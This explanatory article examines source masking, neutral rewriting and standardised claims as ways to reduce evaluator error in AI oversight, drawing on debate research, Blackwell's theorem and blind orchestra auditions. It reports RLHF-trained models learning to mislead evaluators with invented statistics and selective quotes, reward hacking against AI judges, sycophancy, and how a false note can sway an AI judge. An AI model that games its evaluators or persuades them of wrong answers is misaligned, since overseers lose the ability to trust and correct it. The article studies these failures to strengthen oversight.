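# Hiding the Source and Removing the Rhetoric from AI Outputs Shown to Evaluators

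## What is hidden from evaluators, and why

In AI development, an evaluator is the person or AI model that judges an AI system's output, for instance by deciding whether an answer is correct or an agent finished its task. Evaluators make mistakes, and some come from things with little bearing on quality, such as a trusted name on the output or a very confident tone. Information restriction is any rule that withholds part of an output, or of its context, from the evaluator to prevent such mistakes. The practice predates AI. Orchestras have auditioned players behind screens, and many journals send manuscripts to reviewers without the authors' names.

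### Why the evaluator is often the weaker party

Some AI outputs hardly need a judge, because a program can run code against its tests or compare a number with the known answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) contrasts these with creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where developers rely heavily on ratings from human experts or other language models.

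Developers also use the ratings to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with a language model, called an AI judge. An evaluator whose verdicts train or supervise an AI is called its overseer.

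An overseer may know less than the system it oversees. Users now receive multistep derivations and audits of long schedules that they could not have written, and, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, reading such an argument is not enough to know whether to accept it. AI judges may also know less than the models they evaluate, by design. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it natural for developers to train each new model on the previous generation's verdicts. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker evaluator can reliably supervise a stronger AI.

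Debate is one proposal from that field. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner, in the hope that each side will expose the other's errors. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer to the judge. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary chatbot use looks a lot like consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared debate with consultancy in experiments with 507 people in all, on scientific and technological topics that few laypeople know. They designed the experiments so that about half the judges started from a false general belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly where it was (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The judges were choosing between two options, and even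 after reading a debate they were wrong about two times in five. AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that debate helped in three of five pairings of a strong debater and a weak judge. In the other two, the judges tended to summarise the critic's objection as testimony instead of checking it.

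### Approval without correctness

False positives, where an evaluator approves a wrong answer, are the most worrying errors in training. Rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, but Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

The best-known early result comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished three easily confused things: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what score it gets from the automatic reward used in training. They trained small language models with RLHF to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then they paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training. Readers had three minutes per question, and students had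 ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

After training, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering set-up, from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Evaluators put in as much effort as before, or slightly more. They did not know which version of the model had written an output, so a form of source masking was already in place, but it did not prevent these mistakes. They were misled mostly by the content, which included invented statistics, selectively chosen quotations, and arguments that were more coherent than the earlier model's but still wrong.

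Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a serious caveat to this result in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the code that the training pipeline had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text, and that the reward model never saw the passage. When they fixed this in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward gaming disappeared. The gaming also disappeared in a control run that used the newer model but kept the shortened text, so the original effect looks fragile either way. They did not rerun the human study. The original researchers replied that truncation and limited information are part of realistic human evaluation, though their paper mentions neither.

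So the 2024 numbers are good evidence that people under time pressure approve more wrong answers once a model has learned to sound right, but weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. The flaw also shows a risk of hiding information from evaluators. A reward model that cannot see the passage can reward little except plausibility, and carelessly restricting what human judges see could leave them in the same position.

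In later experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, using a smaller AI judge's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then declined. Adding a trained critic to argue against each solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy by about two points, but only once a word limit stopped critics from winning by writing more.

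Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, let a model generate answers to school mathematics problems, judge them itself, and train on its own verdicts. The judge's pass rate went from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap has a simple form. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, and *m* the share of correct answers that it fails. Then

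pass rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*

Since *f* cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*. A model that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 0.80, and Zhou measured 0.74. Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy by suppressing its step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning allowed, accuracy started between 76% and 88%, and the gap was about 0.09 to 0.13.

In Zhou's experiments, the wrong answers that the judge still accepted after training were shorter than before and cleanly laid out, with the error in the arithmetic, so removing florid language would not have exposed them. The most effective fix was to make the judge commit to its own answer first, without hiding anything, including the candidate answer. This judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% for a judge that was merely told to recompute. However, it could solve nearly all of the problems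 itself, which a weak overseer often cannot.

Rhetoric does play a part in other cases. In the experiments of *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating by 48%, to above 80%, and also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's deployed GPT-4o model so flattering that it endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the episode as an example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

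### Evaluators who already expect the answer

An evaluator's expectations can distort their judgment even when the output is plain and they have time to check it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on oversight in *Confirmation bias*, with 106 freelancers who each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer with a warning that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received AI-written suggestions on what to look up.

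The suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Ten people who worked without an AI answer also scored 73%. More worryingly, participants in both groups grew more confident in the AI's answer after doing their own research, including when it was wrong, and a bonus for each correct answer did not remove the effect. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

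An earlier experiment in the same study, with four questions per person, suggests that reading arguments for both sides may be a partial remedy. Among 192 people who questioned an AI system before answering, those who first read such arguments were more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not reliably more accurate overall. The conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation Bias* (2026), limits the null results to the simple methods tested and draws no conclusion from them about multi-round debate.

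Recchia and colleagues also describe their ideal judge, who has no prior leaning and does not know which side the untrusted model favours. This is an argument for source masking, but they note that an evaluator who can guess what the model would claim is already under its influence before any safeguard begins. They call this an implicit consultancy effect, and hiding the source label does not prevent it.

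AI judges with tools are open to the same bias. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, let four AI judges run code and query databases, then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judges got right without it. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and then failed the run anyway. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge likewise reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. Withholding the note would have helped in those cases, where more evidence would not.

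### Three restrictions applied to one argument

Source masking hides which system, person or debate side produced an output but leaves the text unchanged, including any habits of phrasing that might identify the author. Neutral rewriting removes confident, emotional or ornamental language while keeping the content, so the evaluator still sees which facts the author chose, their order and the conclusion. The evaluator also sees any source label unless it is masked separately. Standardising claims changes the output most, turning it into a set of short statements in a fixed format that the evaluator can check one by one. This keeps the author's assertions but removes most of the reasoning that connected them.

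In an invented example, a town has closed a well after finding *E. coli* in the water, and an official must judge an AI system's advice on whether to reopen it.

> **Source: Model K, the water utility's AI adviser, correct in 19 of its last 20 cases**
>
> I caught the March outbreak, and I am telling you without a shred of doubt: the Mill Lane well is safe to reopen. Every further day of delay is cruelty to the 400 families hauling bottled water up their stairs. All three samples taken since the repair came back free of *E. coli*, a spectacular turnaround from eleven positive samples in March. The cracked casing that let the contamination in is now sealed, and the nightmare is over. Reopen the well today.

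Source masking takes away the label and the boast that identifies the author:

> **Source: withheld**
>
> Without a shred of doubt, the Mill Lane well is safe to reopen. Every further day of delay is cruelty to the 400 families hauling bottled water up their stairs. All three samples taken since the repair came back free of *E. coli*, a spectacular turnaround from eleven positive samples in March. A cracked casing let the contamination in. That casing is now sealed, and the nightmare is over. Reopen the well today.

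The pressure on the official is nearly as strong as before. Neutral rewriting, applied to the masked text, removes most of it:

> The Mill Lane well is safe and should reopen today. In March, eleven samples were positive for *E. coli*. The contamination got in through a cracked casing, which is now sealed, and all three samples taken since the repair were free of *E. coli*. While the well is closed, 400 families are using bottled water.

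Reduced to standardised claims, the argument becomes a checklist:

> 1. Eleven samples from the well were positive for *E. coli* in March.
> 2. The contamination entered through a crack in the casing.
> 3. The casing is now sealed.
> 4. All three samples taken after the repair were free of *E. coli*.
> 5. The closure leaves 400 families on bottled water.
> 6. The well is safe to reopen.

The official can now check claims 1, 3 and 4 against the repair log and with the laboratory. Claim 2 is harder to check, and claim 6 is a judgment that the others are supposed to support, though the list no longer shows that connection. Short checks are easier to carry out than one long one, but Zhang and colleagues show that each added check is another chance for human error to make a true claim fail. Splitting an answer into claims doesn't guarantee better verdicts either. Recchia and colleagues had AI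 tools break answers into single facts and check each by web search, and the final judgments were no better than those from asking a model the question directly. If people gain confidence from each confirmed part, a list of five true statements above a false conclusion could even mislead them.

Suppose also that all three clean samples came from one dry week and that the March contamination followed heavy rain. Neither fact appears in any of the four versions.

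Any such restriction should therefore be judged by both what it protects the evaluator against and what useful evidence it removes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a helpful track record made AI advisers more persuasive in final trials where they were wrong half the time, which is a reason to hide Model K's label. But Model K's record of 19 correct cases out of 20 is also a good reason to take its advice seriously, and the official no longer has that record after the first step.

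## When a judge does better with less information

According to a theorem from statistics, an ideal judge never expects to do worse with more information. Masking can therefore improve verdicts only where the judge or the situation departs from the theorem's assumptions. If the official judging the Mill Lane well met those assumptions, they could read Model K's record and then ignore it, so hiding it would be pointless at best. *No Peeking* (Ballantyne and Celniker, 2024), a defence of blind peer review, also notes that removing information from a decision looks likely to make it less accurate.

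### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell proved the theorem in 1951 and generalised it in 1953. It compares signals. A signal is anything whose outcome depends on the truth, even if only loosely, such as a laboratory result, a referee's report or an argument. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing the truth, by deleting part of it, blurring it or adding random errors. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of a test that is right 75% of the time. If someone runs the test twice and forgets the second result, the result they remember is a garbling of the two results together.

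For two signals A and B, *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the theorem as three conditions that hold or fail together:

1. B is a garbling of A.
2. Any decision strategy that a judge can achieve with B, she can also achieve with A.
3. Every judge who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, expects to do at least as well with A as with B. This holds whatever her starting beliefs and whatever each kind of mistake costs.

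The first condition implies the third because a judge who holds A can garble it herself and act as if she had only B, so having A cannot leave her worse off. The converse is more surprising. If every such judge does at least as well with A as with B in every decision, then B must be a garbling of A.

Masked text is a garbling of labelled text, because anyone can delete a label without knowing whether the advice is right. A neutral rewriting is also a garbling if the rewriter works only from the text. A rewriter who knows the subject and corrects an error adds information, and the theorem may then rank neither version above the other.

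The guarantee holds on average, so a good record can still mislead an ideal judge in a particular case. It also assumes that the judge knows how reliable each signal is and combines them correctly, however many there are, and that the signals stay the same whatever she is allowed to see.

### Giving a cue the wrong weight

Suppose a judge must accept or reject an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. She has two signals, the name on the answer and her own assessment of the argument. A respected name is a reason to accept and an unknown one is a reason to reject. Errors in the two signals are independent.

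In the first case, the argument points to the right answer 75% of the time, and the name does so 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each signal multiplies the odds, the argument by 75/25 = 3 and the name by 60/40 = 1.5. When the two agree, the odds are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or 82%. When they disagree, the odds are 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 to 1 in favour of the argument, or 67%. A good judge therefore always sides with the argument and is right 75% of the time. A judge who trusts the name so much that she sides with it in every conflict is right 60% of the time, and masking the name raises her accuracy to 75%.

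In the second case, the argument points to the right answer only 60% of the time and the name 80%. A good judge follows the name and is right 80% of the time. Masking the name lowers her accuracy to 60%.

| | Name masked | Both signals, good judge | Both signals, judge who always follows the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument 75%, name 60% | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Argument 60%, name 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

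A short formula covers both cases and the judges in between. Let *a* be how often the argument points the right way, *s* how often the name does, and *w* the share of conflicts in which the judge sides with the name. If she cannot tell which conflicts the name is likely to win, then

accuracy with both signals = *a* + *w*(*s* − *a*)

Accuracy with the name masked is *a*, so masking gains *w*(*a* − *s*). The gain is positive only if the argument is the better signal. This holds even when the two signals' errors are related. The judge's deference, *w*, affects the size of the gain or loss but not its direction. To justify hiding a label, whoever designs the rule therefore needs to know both that the label sways evaluators and that these evaluators, judging these arguments without it, are more accurate than the label.

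The formula slightly overstates the benefit of masking because it treats all arguments as equally strong. Suppose instead that half of them point the right way 95% of the time and the other half 55%, which still averages 75%, and that the judge can tell which are which. On the weak half, a good judge would follow the name, which is right 60% of the time, and so would be right 77.5% of the time overall. Masking the name would cut that to 75%.

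Masking deprives a good judge of useful information even in the first case, where her accuracy does not change. With both signals, she is 82% sure in the 55% of cases where they agree and 67% sure in the others. With the name hidden, she is 75% sure every time. If the official had to order another water test whenever she was less than 80% sure, she would need one for every decision under masking, but could skip it more than half the time with both signals. An accuracy score does not measure this benefit. An exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* shows that a second, independent run of the 75% test adds nothing to a simple two-way choice, because it either confirms the first result or leaves both options equally likely. It would still help anyone who could investigate further. The 82% figure assumes the signals are independent, and would be lower if the name and the argument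 tended to fail on the same cases.

*Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field study of conference submissions, found that reviewers' preferences about authors were not based on well-calibrated beliefs. Researchers have modelled a similar error in AI debaters that weight an answer by who gave it.

Information other than names can also make a judge worse off. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studied judges whose beliefs are a consistent distortion of what Bayes' rule would give. Except for one family of rules that works only when there are two possible states of the world, every such distortion makes some judge worse off with more information in some decision. His worked example can be applied to the well. Suppose reopening a safe well is worth 20, reopening a contaminated one is worth −30, and keeping it closed is worth 0. The official should then reopen only if she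 is more than 60% sure the well is safe. She starts at 50%. A good test result should move her to about 56%, but she overreacts, moves to 62.5% and reopens. Averaged over all possible results, she loses about 1.7, whereas without the test she would have kept the well closed and lost nothing.

Underreaction does less damage. A judge who moves only part of the way towards the right belief never does worse with some information than with none, but she can do worse with more detailed information than with less. For example, an official who moves half as far as she should earns 5 on average with a test whose two results justify beliefs of 0% and 75%. With a finer test that splits the 75% result into 62.5% and 87.5%, she earns about 4.6, because she wrongly keeps the well closed after the 62.5% result. A Bayesian would earn 5 with either test.

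The case for hiding a cue altogether is much stronger when evaluators overreact to it. The AI judges that Brown and colleagues misled with a false expert note overreacted by dropping verdicts they had already got right. If an evaluator gives a warning too little weight, hiding the warning only removes what little benefit it had.

### Weak evidence that dilutes strong evidence

A judge who knows which signal is best can still use it badly when other signals are present. In what psychologists call the dilution effect, people rely less on informative material when it comes with uninformative material, which they should ignore. Unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like, are a natural place to look for this effect.

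Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade point average (GPA) for one semester. Before predicting, the participants saw the student's earlier GPA and learned that it was the best statistical predictor available. Most also predicted a second student's GPA from the same kind of background information, without an interview. The correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.61 without an interview and 0.31 with one. Using the earlier GPA as the prediction would have given a correlation of 0.65.

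In some of these interviews, the answers were nonsense after a break at the midpoint. The interviewee secretly looked at the first letters of the last two words in each question and answered yes if both came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. Predictions after these interviews were no worse than after honest ones, and participants rated the interviews as at least equally useful.

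A second experiment did not reproduce the drop in accuracy. The 64 students watched recorded interviews, and the correlation between their predictions and actual grades was 0.28 with the interview and 0.26 without it. Earlier GPA also predicted grades less well for these interviewees, at 0.37, so there was weaker evidence to dilute. The loss was still significant when Dana and colleagues pooled the two experiments, but together they covered only 15 semester grades. The safer conclusion is that the interviews added nothing and sometimes reduced accuracy when good evidence was already available.

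People do not seem to expect less information to help. When 169 other students ranked the options by how much they would help accuracy, 57% put an interview with random answers above no interview. Evaluators who choose their own evidence will probably ask for more of it, so someone else may have to impose the restrictions that work.

In these experiments, the student's record was strong evidence and the impression the student made in conversation was weak evidence. Source masking hides the record and keeps the impression, which is the opposite of what would have helped. The interview results support neutral rewriting and standardised claims, which remove conversational material, more than they support hiding the name of a source with a measured track record.

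### Sources that adapt to the judge

Blackwell's theorem compares fixed signals, but authors may write differently if they know what the judge will see. In that case, even a perfectly rational judge can do better by seeing less.

Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, modelled an evaluator who decides in advance whether to learn an author's ability, then receives an imperfect signal of the work's quality. She cannot commit to an acceptance standard beforehand, so she accepts whatever seems worth accepting once she sees it. If she knows the author's ability, she judges doubtful work generously when the author is able and harshly when not. Her standard ends up lower than ideal for able authors and higher than ideal for weak ones. This can reduce effort in both groups, since able authors expect to be accepted anyway and weak ones expect to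 be rejected. Blind review holds everyone to the same standard, which often gives authors better incentives, but the evaluator loses information that would help her decide which work to accept.

The judge does better blind when most authors are able, when acceptance is worth a lot to them, or when the quality signal is precise. She does better when informed about the author under the opposite conditions. Droege (2019) partly explains this in *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts*. If most applicants are able, encouraging effort matters more than screening, and if the quality signal is precise, knowing the author's ability adds little.

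In Droege's own model, the evaluator has a bias against women that everyone knows about. Once the bias passes a certain threshold, the evaluator himself prefers a blind audition, because it gives able women good reason to prepare while less able applicants stay away. This advantage is not guaranteed if luck plays too large a part in the performance.

Information can also be partly hidden. In *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) modelled a worker who can choose whether to show an evaluator a metric that separates hard tasks from easy ones. The worker may prefer revealing a noisy version of the metric to revealing it fully or hiding it, and the noise can leave both the worker and the evaluator better off.

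Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem even when no author is acting strategically, because it also strengthens habits that exploit the judge's weaknesses, such as the wordiness of Kenton and colleagues' critics. In the formula above, this training lowers *a*, the reliability of the argument as this judge reads it.

Masking the source label does little against text that training has made more persuasive, and it can make judgments worse. A verified name or a measured record is often the one cue the system cannot rewrite, so it may stay useful as the text becomes more persuasive. Without the label, the judge has only the text that training has been shaping. Masking helps more when the system writes its own credentials into the text, as Model K did when it claimed to have caught the March outbreak.

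### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

One defence of source masking accepts that a label carries information but holds that a good argument makes it redundant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, made the underlying case in his December 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. Suppose a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener reasonably believes the geologist more. But if both then present full, equally good technical cases with references that check out, their difference in standing should matter very little.

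Yudkowsky explains this with a wet sidewalk. A sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night. Authority behaves the same way if the truth of a claim gives rise to arguments for it, and experts believe the claim because of those arguments. Then

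P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

The expert's belief is a garbling of the argument in Blackwell's sense, so hiding the expert takes no useful information away from an ideal judge who already has the argument.

Yudkowsky says that an argument screens off authority only if the listener can follow it. Suppose that some technical evidence points to the right answer 90% of the time and that an expert always reads it correctly. A judge with the same skill is also right 90% of the time, and the expert's opinion adds nothing. A lay judge who misreads the evidence a quarter of the time is right only 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). If she learns the expert's conclusion and that it came from an expert, she can be right 90% of the time. Because she sometimes misreads the argument, her reading of it does not screen off the expert's opinion. An overseer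 who is weaker than the system being judged is usually in the lay judge's position.

Yudkowsky concedes that authority keeps some value even for skilled readers. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a single step can take intuitions built up over decades. People also often present only a fraction of what convinced them. With an AI system trained to win approval, the causal chain is also in doubt, because the system may have composed the argument to suit the conclusion. Even a judge who can follow every step would want to know that, since it bears on what the system chose not to mention.

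Ballantyne and Celniker consider a possible counterexample to their own defence of blinding. Suppose a reviewer knows that 95% of an author's past papers were good and that her own ability to tell good papers from bad is lower than that. She would then do better to trust the record than to read the paper blind. They accept this in principle but reply that real reviewers can never know when a record is a sound guide, because researchers change topics, methods and collaborators, some let their standards slip after promotion, and the public record leaves out the papers that journals rejected.

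The reply is weaker for AI systems because a developer can score every answer a fixed version of a model gives on a set of test questions, which no journal can do for an author. The reply still has some force when the new task differs from the test questions, or when an update has changed the model since the scoring.

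## Blind auditions and anonymous job applications

Masking a source does the least harm when the evaluator can judge the work well without it. Orchestra auditions nearly meet this condition, because the committee is hiring someone to play and can hear them play. Job applications meet it less well, and in one French experiment anonymity hurt the applicants the government wanted to protect.

### How a screened audition works

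Until the 1970s, the music directors of the major American orchestras largely chose the players themselves, often from the students of a few teachers. The Boston Symphony Orchestra put up a screen for the preliminary round of its auditions in 1952, and most other major orchestras followed between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. According to Flam (2019), *Can blind auditions help women succeed?*, the purpose was to stop conductors from choosing their own students and favourites.

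Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, the best-known study of the practice, describe the procedure. Applicants send a résumé and often a recording, and members of the orchestra use these, with the names visible, to discourage or reject the weaker ones. Up to three live rounds follow:

1. **Preliminary.** Each candidate plays short excerpts, most of which the orchestra has announced in advance, for five to ten minutes. A committee of orchestra members passes as many candidates as it likes. Nearly all orchestras now use a screen here.
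2. **Semifinal.** Practice on screens varies, and some auditions skip this round. The committee generally considers anyone who passes good enough to hire.
3. **Final.** The music director joins the committee, and they can usually see the players.

The winner may then have to play with the orchestra in rehearsals and concerts before receiving a formal offer (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020, *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*). The paper describes a 2014 audition at the Metropolitan Opera Orchestra that drew 208 résumés. About two-thirds of the applicants were out before anyone played behind a screen. Sixty-seven people played in the preliminary round, 15 in the semifinal and two in the final.

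The screen is either a large, heavy cloth that lets sound through or something like a room divider. Each candidate has a number, and only the personnel manager can match numbers to names. Some orchestras roll out a carpet to muffle footsteps, which could reveal a candidate's sex. Without a carpet, the personnel manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes and then make the sound of footsteps himself. A musician writing in New Music USA's *Eyes Wide Shut* adds that candidates may not speak or wear perfume, and that a cough can give them away.

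The players have few other ways to reveal themselves, because everyone plays the same brief excerpts, which leave little room for personal style. Goldin and Rouse contrast this with anonymous journal review, where the referee reads a whole paper with its distinctive prose, methods and citations. Musicians and personnel managers told them that jurors who guess at a player's identity are usually wrong. This evidence is anecdotal, but even a juror who guessed correctly would have only one vote.

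Playing the excerpts well is most of the job, but an orchestra also needs people who play well together. The committee can judge that during the trial period, when it knows who the player is. A blind audition followed by a trial is a rough form of staged disclosure, in which evaluators commit to a judgment on restricted material before they see the rest.

### The same musician with and without a screen

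Goldin and Rouse collected the audition records of eight major orchestras from the late 1950s to 1995. Their sample has 7,065 musicians in 588 rounds from 309 auditions, or 14,121 person-rounds, counting each musician once per round played. Screens hid the players in 84% of preliminary rounds and 78% of semifinals, but in only 17% of finals.

In the simplest comparison, screens appeared to hurt women. In the preliminary rounds of auditions without a semifinal, women's success rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than men's without a screen and 4.8 points lower with one. Goldin and Rouse suspected that screens had encouraged more women to apply, including less qualified ones, though they admit in a footnote that they could not show this. They therefore compared the same musicians' results with and without a screen. About 6% of the musicians had played the same type of round both ways, and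 the main estimates depend on them.

The first four columns below give the share of them who passed each round. The last column gives the screen's estimated effect on a woman's chance of passing relative to a man's, adjusted for year, instrument and other factors, with the standard error in brackets.

| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen | Effect for women relative to men, in points |
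|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% | +11.1 (6.7) |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | 20.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% | −2.5 (25.1) |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% | −23.5 (13.3) |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 13.3% | +33.1 (18.1) |

A standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move an estimate. By the usual convention, an estimate should be at least about twice its standard error to count as different from zero, and none of these four is. Goldin and Rouse call the effects in the first and last rows statistically significant, but that holds only at the looser 10% threshold. The 95% range for the first row runs from about −2 to +24 points, so the screen might have done nothing or might have more than doubled women's chances. The result for finals comes from very few people, with women winning four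 times in 17 appearances behind a screen and twice in 23 without one.

In semifinals the screen seemed to hurt women, and this result held across periods, instruments and orchestras. Goldin and Rouse suggest that committees may have wanted more women in the final, which they could arrange only if they could see who was playing. If so, the screen was blocking bias in favour of women in that round and against them in the others.

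The effect on who got the job was smaller and no clearer. A screen in every round raised a woman's chance of winning the job by about one point relative to a man's, with a standard error of 1.3. Since fewer than 3% of candidates win, one point would be a large improvement if it were real. Goldin and Rouse also analysed the players listed in the concert programmes of 11 orchestras. Screens were associated with a 7.5-point rise in the chance that a new member was a woman, but this estimate was not statistically significant either. Taken at face value, it would account for 30% of the growth in women's share of new hires, which rose from about 10% before 1970 to 35% in the 1990s. An earlier working paper of the same title (Goldin and Rouse, 1997) put the figure between 30% and 55%.

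### The dispute of 2019

In their conclusion, Goldin and Rouse wrote that the screen raised women's chances by 50% in certain preliminary rounds and "severalfold" in the final. Journalists and speakers repeated the 50% figure for years. Harvard Kennedy School's *Orchestrating Impartiality*, a summary for practitioners, opens by stating without qualification that blind auditions reduce biased hiring and increase the number of women.

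Jonatan Pallesen, a Danish data scientist, criticized the study in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* (2019). He pointed out that the raw comparison shows the opposite effect and argued that the same-musician samples are too small to support any conclusion. He found one result in the main table below the 5% threshold, with a p-value of 0.042. Because the table contains at least eight tests, he applied the standard correction of multiplying by eight, which gave about 0.33. The 0.042 result concerns a slightly different question, whether a woman's own chance of winning a final changed with the screen, but the objection applies to the other results too.

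The Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman agreed, writing that nobody should make "a big deal about point estimates when the standard errors are so large" (quoted in Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra*). He could not at first find the source of the 50%. When he did, according to Hot Air (2019), he said that the claim did not belong in the conclusion without its standard error. The 50% is close to the relative rise from 19.3% to 28.6% in the first row of the table.

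Christina Hoff Sommers of the American Enterprise Institute made the criticism in the Wall Street Journal. In the passage that Independent Women's *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019) reproduces, she says, not quite correctly, that the same-musician comparison used three of the eight orchestras. Goldin and Rouse used all eight for the comparison as a whole, and three for an additional check on orchestras that had changed their rules. The check gave a smaller benefit for women, 4.1 points with a standard error of 3.9.

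In an interview with Flam, Goldin replied that the 50% figure came from people who had auditioned both with and without a screen, and that it applied only to certain stages. Flam adds that noisy data do not show that the screen had no effect or that nobody discriminated. *From the Archives*, a post on the blog Graph Paper Diaries, defends the study by pointing out that Goldin and Rouse said in their abstract that some standard errors were large and one persistent effect went the other way, and did not mention the 50% figure there.

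The critics are right that the 50% figure should not be quoted as a measured effect. But they have not shown that screens made no difference, because samples this small could easily miss a useful effect. The study is much weaker evidence for source masking in general than its reputation suggests.

### Later studies of orchestras

Fang and O'Flaherty identified Asian musicians by surname in the rosters of eight orchestras between 1931 and 1995. After allowing for differences between orchestras and between years, they estimated that orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians with blind auditions as without. The estimate is more than four times its standard error. But they had no record of who auditioned, so they could not separate the effect of fairer juries from that of a growing number of Asian applicants. They argue that blind auditions may themselves increase applications,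 since auditions are expensive and musicians who expect discrimination may not apply.

In a more recent study, *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024) gathered records of 322 hiring competitions that 13 French orchestras held between 2001 and 2021. They excluded first rounds and any round whose candidates had come through an earlier unscreened one, since a biased jury might already have shaped that group. With the remaining 1,339 performances, they asked whether the effect of the screen depended on how many women normally play the instrument.

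When juries could see the players, they favoured whichever sex was in the majority on that instrument. On an instrument with 10% women, the estimates imply that a woman's odds of passing were about half a man's without a screen and one and a half times a man's with one. Parodi and colleagues suggest that a woman who has stuck with the trombone through years of training is likely to be better than average. On an instrument with 75% women, men gained from the screen instead.

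This may help explain why the American results were so mixed. An average over all instruments combines the gains of women whom a screen helps with the losses of women whom it hurts, so it could be near zero even if every jury were biased. A weakness of the French study is that it compares different musicians and assumes that screened juries choose the better player.

A screen also prevents a jury from using a player's background in their favour. Anthony Tommasini, a New York Times critic, called in 2020 for an end to blind auditions for this reason. *In view of continuing racial disparities, should orchestras eliminate “blind” auditions?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020) quotes his figures from a 2014 study, in which 1.8% of players in top ensembles were Black and 2.5% were Latino. A screen doesn't help musicians who never reach the audition, and it stops a committee from making up for this.

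### Anonymous résumés

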